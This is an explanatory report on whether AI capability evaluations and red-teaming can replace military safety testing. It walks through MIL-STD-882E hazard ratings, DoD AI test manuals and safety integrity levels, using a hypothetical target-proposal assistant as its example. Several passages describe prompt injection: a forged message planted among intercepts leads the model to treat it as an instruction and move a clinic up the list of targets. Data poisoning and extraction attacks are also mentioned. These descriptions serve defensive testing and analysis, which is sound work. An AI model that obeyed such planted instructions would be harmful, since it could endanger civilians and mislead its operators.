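# Whether capability evaluations and red-teaming can substitute for domain-specific military safety testing

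## What is being compared?

Armed forces have begun to use general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind commercial chatbots, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many tasks. The companies that build these models test them before release with capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and red-teaming, a deliberate search for ways to make it fail or produce something harmful. Military safety testing is an older practice for equipment that can kill people by accident. Testers take a specific system in a specific use, work out what could go wrong, check that the designers have dealt with it, and put the result in front of the people who will operate it. People disagree about whether the companies' tests can replace the military ones.

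The dispute exists because commercial models reached military users with safety evidence that developers had produced for other purposes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how a laboratory usually assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the model's responses for harmfulness, compares the scores with those of earlier versions or a chosen threshold, and publishes the results as grounds for release. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) reports that existing safety benchmarks cover general social risks and do not test whether a model follows the legal and ethical rules of military operations. Meanwhile, the US Department of Defense is rapidly expanding its use of AI across operations, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley.

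### An assistant that proposes targets

Suppose a military headquarters installs a language-model assistant that reads intelligence reports and proposes targets for an officer to approve. This example is hypothetical but close to actual use. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reports that the Israel Defense Forces have used general-purpose models in Gaza to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which then guided the choice of targets.

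The assistant takes in text: transcripts of intercepted calls, often machine-translated; reports from patrols and informants; analysts' notes on drone and satellite images; and a database of known sites, including a list of hospitals, schools and other places that the force may not attack. A standing instruction sets out what counts as a military objective and the format of the answers. The assistant produces a ranked list of proposed targets. Each entry has a location, a description, a paragraph of reasons, links to the reports behind them, and a note on civilians nearby.

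An officer works through the list and, for each entry, can open the underlying reports, ask for more intelligence, reject the proposal or approve it. Only approved proposals go to the people who plan strikes, and the assistant is not connected to any weapon. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in a simulated military crisis, distinguishes chatbots that advise human decision-makers, semi-autonomous systems that suggest courses of action but cannot execute them, and agents that act on their own authority. The target-proposal assistant is in the second category. It is a decision-support system, software that gives people information or recommendations and leaves the decision to them.

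The officer is also what AI researchers call a human in the loop. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an arrangement in which people keep decision-making authority by reviewing and approving actions before a system carries them out. It also defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. The value of the officer's check depends heavily on how strong that tendency is when the officer still has sixty entries to clear at three in the morning.

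### The model and the system around it

Bengio and colleagues define a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. They define a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use it in practice. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, defines a system more broadly, to include the hardware, software, facilities, personnel, data and services needed to perform a function in a stated environment. By this definition, the target-proposal assistant, as a system, consists of the language model, the feeds that supply its reports, the screen, the officer, the officer's training, and the procedure that sets how many entries one person clears in a shift.

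This matters because a system can fail even when the model inside it makes no error. Suppose an informant reports in March that fighters have moved into an empty farmhouse. The fighters leave in April, and the family who own it come back. In May, an update to the data feed strips the dates from older reports. The model then summarises the informant's report accurately enough to get full marks on a reading-comprehension test, and proposes the farmhouse as a target. The officer sees a fluent paragraph with a source attached and approves the target.

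A system can also be safer than its model alone. If the model invents a detail, a screen that shows the original sentence beside the summary may let the officer catch it. Neither a high score nor a mediocre one for the model therefore settles whether the system is safe. Bengio and colleagues describe a more general "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

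Military testers already work at both levels. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lets testers test the model as a standalone component and requires them to test its interaction with the other components and with the human-machine team. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, also treats the data, the models trained on it, and the systems that contain those models as separate things to test.

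### What each kind of test does

In a capability evaluation, evaluators usually give a model a fixed set of tasks and score its answers against a key or with the help of judges. A set standardised so that researchers can compare models is called a benchmark. Johns and colleagues built one such benchmark, ARMOR 2025, on the Law of War, the Rules of Engagement and the Joint Ethics Regulation (a US military code of conduct). It measures a model's accuracy and refusals across types of military decision. For the target-proposal assistant, an evaluator might collect five hundred intelligence reports with known answers and calculate how often the model picks out the right building in those reports. A test like this can have entirely military content and still examine only the model, without the officer, the screen or the data feed.

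Red-teaming looks for failures, and a team that finds a serious one has succeeded even if it cannot say how often the failure would occur in use. A red-teamer might plant a forged message among the intercepts, worded so that the assistant treats it as an instruction and moves a clinic to the top of the list. If the attempt fails, the tester changes the wording and tries again. In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI* (2025), Robert Callahan of Scale AI, a company whose work includes testing AI models, says the US military should create specialist teams to design scenarios that try to fool AI systems into violating the law of armed conflict.

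The term "red-teaming" causes some confusion because it has an older meaning in cybersecurity. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that a cybersecurity red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, red-teaming has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs. Khlaaf and Myers West think its closest equivalent in conventional testing is boundary or stress testing, in which engineers try inputs at the edge of what a system should handle.

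Red-teaming and benchmarking also overlap in practice. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) repeats the conclusion of a study of red-teaming on a hundred generative AI products that the two are fundamentally different. But developers often collect adversarial prompts into a fixed set, run the set against each new model and publish the proportion that succeeded. Kaur analyses one such set, the 520-prompt AdvBench, as a passive benchmark. A fixed set makes results comparable across models, but it removes the main reason for using a tester, who can adapt when an attempt fails.

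Military safety testing starts with a specific use. The people responsible for the target-proposal assistant would list the ways it could lead to a strike on civilians, hopefully including the missing dates. Engineers might then add a filter that holds back any report without a date, and a tester would confirm that it works. Next, in operational testing, typical users work with the complete system under realistic conditions. Intelligence officers might use the assistant for a week at full message load while observers plant errors and count how many the officers approve. Testing the model alone could not produce that count, because it would depend on the model, screen, people and workload together.

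As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures for it mature. The exercise just described follows the logic of military testing but is not an established procedure for language models.

### Hazards, thresholds and safety cases

Safety engineers use several ordinary words in narrow senses, and AI researchers use some of the same words differently. The Department of Defense standard defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event resulting in death, injury, damage or other harm. In the farmhouse case, the hazard is that undated reports reach the model, and the mishap is the strike on the family. Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard more loosely, as any event or activity with the potential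 to cause harm, whether or not it involves a particular system in a particular use.

The Department's September 2023 amendment to the 2012 standard makes it fairly clear that a strike on the wrong house is a matter for system safety. The original foreword focused on protecting personnel, equipment and property from accidents. According to Hales (2023), *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendment added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword, defined such harm to include the death or injury of civilians in military operations, and listed civilian-harm requirements among the examples of what a programme has to identify and document.

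A risk threshold is the level of risk above which nobody may use a system without further measures. It can be a number or a judgement by someone with the authority to make it. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, as Khlaaf and Myers West recount. The Department of Defense standard relies on judgement, defining acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without additional mitigation. A capability score supplies neither kind of threshold. If a model picks out the right building in 94 per cent of reports, whoever has to accept the risk still needs to know what happens in the other 6 per cent, how often the officer catches the error, and who lives in the building.

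Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that it serves its purpose in its real setting. A system can pass one and fail the other. The filter for undated reports might work exactly as specified and still block so many useful reports that the officers switch it off in the first week. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) uses verification in this sense but groups validation with specification, under the heading of defining the system's purpose. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" in yet another sense. In the Department of Defense manual's account of model training, a validation dataset comes from the same population as the training data, and developers use it to adjust the model's settings. A developer who reports good validation results may therefore have shown nothing about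 how the system performs in a headquarters at night.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Bengio and colleagues and Khlaaf and Myers West define it in nearly the same way, though they disagree with each other's communities about much else. For the target-proposal assistant, the main claim might be that trained officers at this headquarters, using this version of the software, will not approve strikes on protected sites more often than an agreed rate. Smaller claims would support it: the model reads reports in the local language accurately, the feed preserves dates, and officers reject bad proposals under a full workload. Each claim needs its own evidence. A capability evaluation could plausibly support the claim about reading, but it doesn't test whether the feed preserves dates.

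### Three different claims

People who argue about capability evaluations, red-teaming and military safety testing tend to slide between three claims.

The replacement claim is that the newer methods can do the job of military safety testing, so a force may deploy a model on the basis of their results. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, attribute this position to AI laboratories and reject it, calling the newer methods "a weak substitute" for established testing. A force can also act on the claim without anyone having defended it, if it installs a commercial model, cites the developer's published results and does no further testing.

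The partial-evidence claim is that the newer methods can supply some of what military safety testing needs. Callahan recommends red-teaming and benchmarks specific to each military use, with testing continuing for as long as the system is in service. The article concedes that generic, off-the-shelf models are not sufficient for the battlefield. (Callahan's employer has a commercial interest in use-specific benchmarks.) Kaur reaches a similar position from statistics, arguing that a safety evaluation supports a limited set of propositions, which can be calculated and which a laboratory should state.

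The no-contribution claim is that capability evaluations and red-teaming add nothing to military safety testing. Kaur disputes a similar view, that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. Khlaaf and Myers West criticize the newer methods harshly but do not hold the no-contribution claim. They allow that adapting systematic safety thinking to capability evaluations can have constructive results, but they object to substituting such evaluations for the analysis of hazards in a particular use.

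Evidence can refute one of these claims without refuting another. The replacement claim is false if military testing can establish even one necessary thing that the newer methods cannot. A good candidate is how officers at full workload respond to a plausible but wrong proposal. That finding would not affect the partial-evidence claim. If a red team finds a single hazard that the analysts missed, the no-contribution claim is false, but the case for replacement is no stronger. The partial-evidence claim is harder to test because it is vague until someone specifies which part of the safety case a result supports and how strongly.

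The same method can be used to test different things. A red team could attack the whole target-proposal assistant, with real officers at the screens and a realistic flow of reports. It would then be carrying out part of an operational test, whatever its members called it. Some of the disagreement about red-teaming is really about the habit of applying it to a model on its own.

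## What does military safety testing require?

In the United States, military safety testing follows two sets of rules. System-safety engineers use MIL-STD-882, which defines "hazard" and "mishap", to work out what could hurt someone and who has to accept the remaining risk. Test organisations follow separate instructions and manuals to find out how the system behaves when people use it.

The current revision of MIL-STD-882 is 882E, issued in May 2012 and amended in September 2023. A standards catalogue lists the amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as active and most current, and the Air Force (2026) still cited 882E in a safety supplement dated 1 May. Hales reports that a working group considered 31 civil standards as replacements and found one plausible candidate, but rejected it, partly because it did not require anyone to approve a risk before people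 were exposed to it. In a 2024 status report, DeLuca counted 62 gaps in 882E and said the Air Force would prepare a revision F if the working group recommended it and the department's standardisation council agreed.

### Finding hazards and rating them

The process starts with a plan and a hazard tracking system, which keeps a running record of each hazard, its rating, the measures against it and the acceptance of any remaining risk. Analysts then look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the interfaces between people and machines, and the intended use. The Department of Defense standard counts commercial off-the-shelf products as software, so it covers a language model even if a company built it for other customers. However, the more detailed analyses apply only if the contract names them. One of these is functional hazard analysis, in which engineers examine what would happen if the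 system performed each of its functions wrongly, late or out of order.

Analysts assign each hazard a severity category based on the worst of several kinds of loss. The table omits the standard's environmental criteria.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical (2) | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
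| Marginal (3) | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible (4) | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Under $100,000 |

They then estimate the probability of the mishap and read the risk level from a matrix.

| Probability | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
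| Probable (B) | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Eliminated (F) | Cannot occur | – | – | – | – |

A single death is enough for the top severity category, so a strike that kills one civilian gets the same severity as one that kills forty. The risk from a hazard that could kill someone is therefore always rated Medium or higher unless the hazard is eliminated.

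The ranges come from an optional appendix, though a programme that uses numbers must record its definitions. Their origin is less scientific than it appears. According to slides presented in 2005 to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a committee had too few levels to go down by factors of ten, so it jumped from one in a thousand to one in a million. The slides trace the one-in-a-million figure to munitions work, where it seemed impossible to approach.

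A probability also needs an exposure, such as one flight hour, one missile firing or one year of service, and the choice can change the rating. Suppose officers at the headquarters with the target-proposal assistant work three shifts a day and clear sixty entries per shift, or 65,700 a year. If each entry carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a strike on the wrong house, the risk per entry is Remote. Over a year, the expected number of such strikes is about 0.66, and the chance of at least one is about 48 per cent, which is Frequent. Readers of a safety document should therefore check which exposure a "Remote" rating is based on.

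### How much rigour the software needs

The Department of Defense standard requires engineers to assess how much control software has and how severe the consequences of its failure could be. Together, these determine a criticality index, which sets the minimum analysis and testing. Engineers can often estimate a valve's failure rate from records of similar valves, but the standard does not allow this for software because a software function is usually specific to its application and has no comparable failure history. The table gives the index for software whose failure could kill someone.

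| Control category | What the software does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no opportunity for safe intervention | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
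| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, where avoiding a mishap needs no operator action | 3 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and provides no safety information | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4, which applies to less severe mishaps, requires only safety-specific tests.

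The target-proposal assistant only gives information to an officer, but it is not "influential" software, because the officer must act to avoid a mishap. If it proposes an occupied farmhouse, for example, the officer has to reject the entry. Category 3 covers software that informs critical decisions, but it applies only when there are several independent safeguards for each hazard. If the officer is the only safeguard, the assistant does not qualify. None of the definitions fits it exactly, and a cautious engineer would probably choose category 2 and do the full set of analyses until the headquarters had added more safeguards.

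A programme that skips the required work can still go ahead, but it must record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1 or Serious at index 2. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing analysis or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Developers of commercial models may refuse to hand over what the analysis needs. The standard treats that missing evidence as risk, and good scores on other tests do not remove that risk.

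An appendix to the standard gives example criteria based on how many safeguards remain after a software fault. If only one independent interlock or human action stands between the fault and a catastrophe, the risk is Serious. With two it is Medium, and with three it is Low. This scale rates a software cause within a hazard, so it can reach Low where the main matrix cannot. Only independent safeguards count, and an officer who reads only the assistant's own stated reasons is hardly an independent check on it.

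### Reducing the risk and signing for it

Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard by choosing a different design. If they can't, they change the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, then add engineered features that interrupt the events leading to it, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The order runs from most to least effective. For hazards that could kill, programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone, and no amount of training can justify rating a hazard as Eliminated. Human review of every target, often the first safeguard that defenders of military AI mention, is a procedure and therefore belongs in the least effective category.

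Engineers then check that each measure is in place and works. A named person must accept any remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. Under the acquisition rules that accompanied the 2012 text, the service's acquisition executive accepts High risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the programme manager accepts Medium and Low ones, according to slides from another NDIA event. A representative of the users must also formally agree to Serious and High risks, but the procedure includes no representative for civilians who live near a proposed target.

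The standard does not forbid fielding a system at High risk, but it requires a senior official to sign for a specific hazard at a specific rating. The acceptance covers one configuration in one setting, so the risk would have to be reconsidered if the model were updated or the system were moved to a region with a different language. After fielding, the programme office must keep looking for new hazards and get a new acceptance if a risk turns out to be higher than it thought.

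It is less clear how often programmes apply all this to software that only supports planning. The standard covers any Department of Defense system, but according to Hales, the policy behind the 2023 amendment on civilian harm was about future weapons and features such as aborting a strike after launch.

### Safety Integrity Levels

People often cite another scale, the Safety Integrity Level (SIL), in arguments about AI safety. It comes from IEC 61508, a civil standard for the electronic systems that keep chemical plants and other industrial equipment safe. A SIL applies to a safety function, which is an action that prevents a specific accident, such as closing a valve when tank pressure gets too high. Engineers use one of two measures, depending on how often the function has to act.

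| Level | Probability of failure on demand (function needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (function needed more often or continuously) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

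Suppose the pressure in a tank runs too high once every ten years, and the plant's owners will tolerate an explosion no more than once every 5,000 years. The tank's safety valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

These levels apply only partly to defence. MIL-STD-882E does not use them, and its criticality index sets the amount of work required without guaranteeing a failure rate. Defence does make limited use of civil standards. Hales records a briefing to the American working group on IEC 63187-1, a 2022 standard on system safety for complex systems and defence. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes using the car industry's safety standard on military programmes, because MIL-STD-882E defines few specific measures for each level of risk. ISO 26262 is adapted from IEC 61508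 and has its own integrity levels.

For the target-proposal assistant, a SIL would most naturally apply to a filter that blocks any proposal to target a protected site. The filter is ordinary software with a single function. If the assistant proposes protected sites every day, the hourly column applies, and even SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in about eleven years of continuous operation.

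Assigning a SIL to the language model makes much less sense, because SILs apply to safety functions and the model's job is to propose targets. A model that picks out the wrong building in 6 per cent of reports does not reach SIL 1, even though 6 per cent falls within that level's range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. IEC 61508 also prescribes development methods for the software at each level, because a software fault recurs whenever the same conditions do, while worn parts fail more or less at random. A measured failure rate would therefore not be enough to assign a level without evidence of how engineers built the software.

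### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system. The contractor and the programme office test components, then the assembled system, against the specification and fix what fails. A Department of Defense (2020) engineering instruction requires programme managers to plan for software safety and for the integration of commercial software. It also requires major programmes, but not smaller ones, to undergo a technical risk assessment by people outside the programme's chain of command. A cheap software subscription can therefore get less independent scrutiny than an expensive truck, even if the software is more likely to cause civilian deaths.

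An independent test agency carries out operational testing. It checks whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the system (effectiveness), whether they can operate and maintain it in the field (suitability), and whether it survives attack. For weapons, it also checks whether they destroy their intended targets. By law, a major programme cannot move to full-rate production until it has completed this testing. The operational test office must approve the test plans for the most important systems. The Pentagon cut that office's staff in 2025.

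The Department of Defense manual of December 2024, numbered 5000.101, adapts operational testing to AI. It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and leaves out generative AI for now. It is still the most detailed official account of what testing a military AI system should involve, and it separates four kinds of dataset:

- Training data, from which the model learns. Testers may not use it to judge operational performance.
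- Validation data, which developers use to adjust the model's settings.
- Test data, which developers and testers share, so that both measure the finished model in the same way.
- Independent test data, which testers withhold from developers and which has no examples in common with the other sets.

Testers need the withheld set because developers who know the questions can tune a model until it answers them, even without meaning to. The independent set must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs, and include conditions unlike those in the training data. For the target-proposal assistant, that could mean reports from a newly occupied district, in an unfamiliar dialect, with some coordinates reversed. The set should also grow over time, and the manual suggests measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely it resembles the operational environment.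 Testers are also supposed to obtain the training data, trained parameters and training methods, and to have that access written into the contract. Few commercial buyers get comparable access.

After testing the model, testers examine it inside the complete system. They run operational test cases, look at the consequences of possible errors, and check whether moving the model to the military's hardware has changed it, for example because engineers compressed it to fit. Live-fire testing, which originally meant shooting at vehicles to see what survived, here includes attacks on the AI, in which testers try to poison its data, deceive it with crafted inputs, and extract information from it. These attacks are similar to red-teaming, but they target a system in its military setting.

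Tests of users and the system together must establish whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time to prevent harm. The manual calls for operators to be assessed quantitatively, including with cognitive and physiological measurements. A tester could record how long each officer spends on an entry, whether they open the underlying reports, and how both change from the first hour of a shift to the eighth. Methods for this kind of testing are still at an early stage. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Proposed Standard* describes a working group that is trying to establish an initial methodology and metrics for testing AI with the people who use it.

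Testing also continues after fielding. The programme manager must specify in advance what will trigger new tests, and the test organisations support monitoring that can detect changes in the incoming data and return the system to an earlier version.

### Autonomous weapons and the British approach

Weapons that choose their own targets face additional rules. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets guidelines to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

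Designers of such a weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Testers must show that it works as expected and stays within the time and area its operators intended, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. If it can't stay within those limits, it must stop or ask for instructions. Unless the weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials review it before formal development and again before fielding. When engineers change the software, testers repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work.

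These requirements would probably not apply to the target-proposal assistant, because it is not connected to a weapon and an officer selects each target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That change could bring the assistant under the directive.

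The rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to raise concerns about a revision that compresses testing or curtails human judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. The deadline passed in early September, and the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version.

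In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, whose first part came out in November 2024, covers AI across defence, not only in weapons. It requires the main parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical as well as technical risks. It works alongside older British safety rules that require a project to produce a safety case, which argues that the system as a whole is safe enough. American engineers instead build a log of hazards and record an acceptance for each. Every entry in a log can be correct without anyone having explained why the whole system is safe enough.

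Safety cases can also miss serious dangers. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was already safe and missed the danger that destroyed it. The American and British approaches may be converging somewhat. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose an assurance process for the Department of Defense that includes claims-based assurance, which uses the same style of reasoning as a safety case.

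### A short hazard analysis of the target-proposal assistant

The table applies the 882E method to three hazards. The exposure is one year at one headquarters, and all the numbers behind the ratings are invented. A real analysis would cover many more hazards, but these are enough to show where the difficulties are.

| Hazard | Causes | Initial rating | Measures | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
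| The site list is out of date | A clinic moves into a new building; the assistant uses an old copy of the list | 1A, High | Use the live list; block sites that nobody has checked in 72 hours; require a recent image | 1D, Serious |
| A mistranslated intercept makes a civilian house look military | Slang or poor audio; the officer can't understand the original | 1A, High | A linguist listens to the recording; require a second source that is not an intercept | 1D, Serious |
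| A planted message changes the assistant's ranking | The model treats text in an intercept as an instruction | 1A, High | Use separate software to enforce the site list; show the officer which message moved an entry | 1C, High |

If 1 in 2,000 of the site list's 65,700 entries a year concerns a building that has become a clinic or a shelter since the last update, there will be about 33 dangerous proposals a year. If the officer catches nine in ten of these, and strike planners catch nine in ten of the rest, about 0.33 wrong strikes a year will get through. The probability of at least one in a given year is then 28 per cent, which falls in the Frequent category.

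If the live list and the 72-hour rule remove 99 per cent of these cases, the expected number falls to 0.0033 a year. The risk is still High, because Occasional probability and Catastrophic severity combine to make High. If a recent image then exposes nine in ten of the remaining errors, the expected number falls to 0.00033 a year and the risk to Serious. Reaching Medium would require a further reduction of more than three hundredfold.

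The calculation multiplies the catch rates, which is valid only if they are independent. If the officer and the strike planners consult the same outdated list, they will make the same mistake, and most of the original 33 proposals could get through. An analyst should find out where each person gets their information before counting that person as a separate safeguard.

Intercepted calls can be mistranslated. For example, a caller says that his cousins are bringing pipes to the house on Thursday, and "pipes" is translated as "launch tubes". Suppose a fifth of all proposals depend mainly on an intercept, and 1 in 1,000 of those contains such an error, which is about 13 a year. An officer who doesn't know the language might catch only half, because the English reads well. If the planners again catch nine in ten of the rest, the result is about 0.66 wrong strikes a year. Adding a linguist who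 catches 95 per cent of the errors would cut this to 0.033, and a second source that exposes 99 per cent of what is left would cut it to 0.00033. The linguist would have about 36 recordings to check every day, so the headquarters would need to keep that post filled.

The planted message is harder to rate because an enemy who finds wording that works will use it again, so there is no stable frequency to estimate. The analyst has to use the standard's verbal descriptions instead. Separate software can keep listed clinics off the target list whatever the model outputs, but it can't protect an unlisted house. The rating therefore stays High, and the acquisition executive would have to sign to accept the risk.

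Test results could replace some of the invented numbers. A capability evaluation could measure the rate of translation errors, provided it used recordings like the ones the headquarters receives. The officer's catch rate affects all three ratings, and a real analysis would have to take it from an operational test at full workload.

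## Why do critics reject the substitution?

Khlaaf and Myers West argued against the replacement claim in an April 2025 paper. They argue that a system is safe or unsafe only in a particular use and setting, and that the public should decide how much risk is tolerable there. They also say that AI developers have changed the meaning of safety engineering terms and made safety claims without figures that outsiders could check. A force that relies on capability evaluations and red-teaming therefore can't know whether its system meets any accepted level of safety. In an AI Now Institute statement on the paper, Khlaaf complained that "vague claims of capabilities" were displacing proven methods of evaluation.

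The conclusion follows from only part of this argument. If safety depends on how a system is used, a test that leaves out that use can't establish safety, no matter who sets the threshold or how the terms are defined. The other premises help explain how the substitution came about, and some of them are weaker.

### Safety depends on the use

Khlaaf and Myers West define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, a definition they take from an international guide for standards writers. What is tolerable depends on what a system does and where, so they conclude that no general test of safety is possible. They draw a comparison with type certification in aviation, in which the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against airworthiness requirements for that design and has no procedure for certifying a vehicle in general. They argue that scoring a general-purpose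 model on puzzles and then using it to find targets is contrary to this practice.

The analogy is good, but it supports more use of the developers' evidence than the critics suggest. The aviation authority also issues type certificates for engines and propellers. An engine maker can certify an engine once and sell it to several aircraft manufacturers, who still have to certify their aircraft. Evidence about a component can therefore carry over from one use to another. But an engine's certificate comes with operating limits, and the aircraft's designers stay within them. A developer who reports that a model answers 94 per cent of questions correctly has not usually said under what conditions the figure holds.

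Some hazards do carry over. If a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is summarising, it will probably do the same in the headquarters' target-proposal assistant, and a red team can discover this without seeing an intercepted call. But the red team can't tell from the model alone how much harm would follow, because the same failure might lead to an unwanted order in a shopping assistant or a strike on a clinic in the target-proposal assistant.

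Researchers who work on other dangers have reached a similar view. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concentrated on catastrophic misuse and loss of control. They treat a model's capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. They write that benchmarks are most useful for indicating whether a capability exists, and don't measure how likely it is to be used in practice or how serious that use would be.

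### Who decides how safe is safe enough?

The argument about thresholds rests on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer. As Khlaaf and Myers West describe it, Starr held that engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how much harm it would do, and society decides whether to accept that risk. He thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ended with the estimate, and that letting experts make the decision too was a sign of an autocratic society.

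Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. On the individual scale, each further day that the same person suffers counts for more than the last, so one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each. The societal scale covers events that harm many people at once. Starr believed democracies used a mixture of the two, while autocratic governments and military organisations gave too much weight to the societal scale. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI developers have now taken over the public's part of the decision and justify lower standards by pointing to an arms race with China.

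This may describe civil nuclear power fairly, but it describes military practice poorly. A committee chose the probability levels in MIL-STD-882E, officials accept the risks, and nobody in the procedure represents the people who live near a target. Starr's remark about military organisations suggests that this would not have surprised him. The critics therefore can't claim that existing military thresholds came from democratic deliberation. They can still point to a real difference, though a smaller one than they describe, because the person who signs for a risk under the standard works for an elected government and a developer's safety team does not.

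Starr's figures also do not transfer easily. Besides his upper bound of one death a year for every 10,000 people, he proposed a design target of one death a year for every 100 million. (In a footnote, Khlaaf and Myers West convert the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but the correct figure is 0.01.) In a district of 200,000 people, the upper bound would permit 20 deaths a year from mistaken strikes, and the design target would permit one death in 500 years. Few people would knowingly accept the upper bound, and it is hard to see how a headquarters could show that it had met the target. People might tolerate living near a nuclear power station partly because they use electricity, but the people in the district get no benefit from the target-proposal assistant.

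Khlaaf and Myers West accept that agreeing on thresholds could take years or decades, and they want new bodies drawn from civil society, legislatures and the judiciary to set them. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend deliberation among several kinds of stakeholders. They add that thresholds based on capability can implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. This is perhaps the most useful version of the point about democracy, because someone always chooses how much risk to accept, and people outside the company can't dispute that choice if it is hidden in a capability threshold.

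### Familiar words with new meanings

Developers often use "safety" to mean either alignment, which is whether a model pursues the aims people intend, or limits on dangerous capabilities. Khlaaf and Myers West object that both meanings concern a system's aims or what someone might do with it. Safety engineers also want to prevent harm that a system causes while working as intended. In the farmhouse strike, for example, the family dies even though the model has no hostile aim and nobody misuses it.

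Khlaaf and Myers West think the change in meaning has had political effects. US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 speech that the AI future would be won by building, not by "hand-wringing about safety", and mentioned reliable power plants. They reply that safety engineering exists to make power plants reliable. A politician who dismisses "safety" in the AI sense can also weaken this older discipline.

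The critics also object that Google DeepMind's framework had described a robustness target "set based on a safety case", which reverses the order safety engineers expect. Engineers should first set the target by deciding how much risk is tolerable, then use the safety case to argue that the system meets it. The critics also object to treating a safety case as a mitigation, because engineers use it to examine hazards and to show whether mitigations are sufficient.

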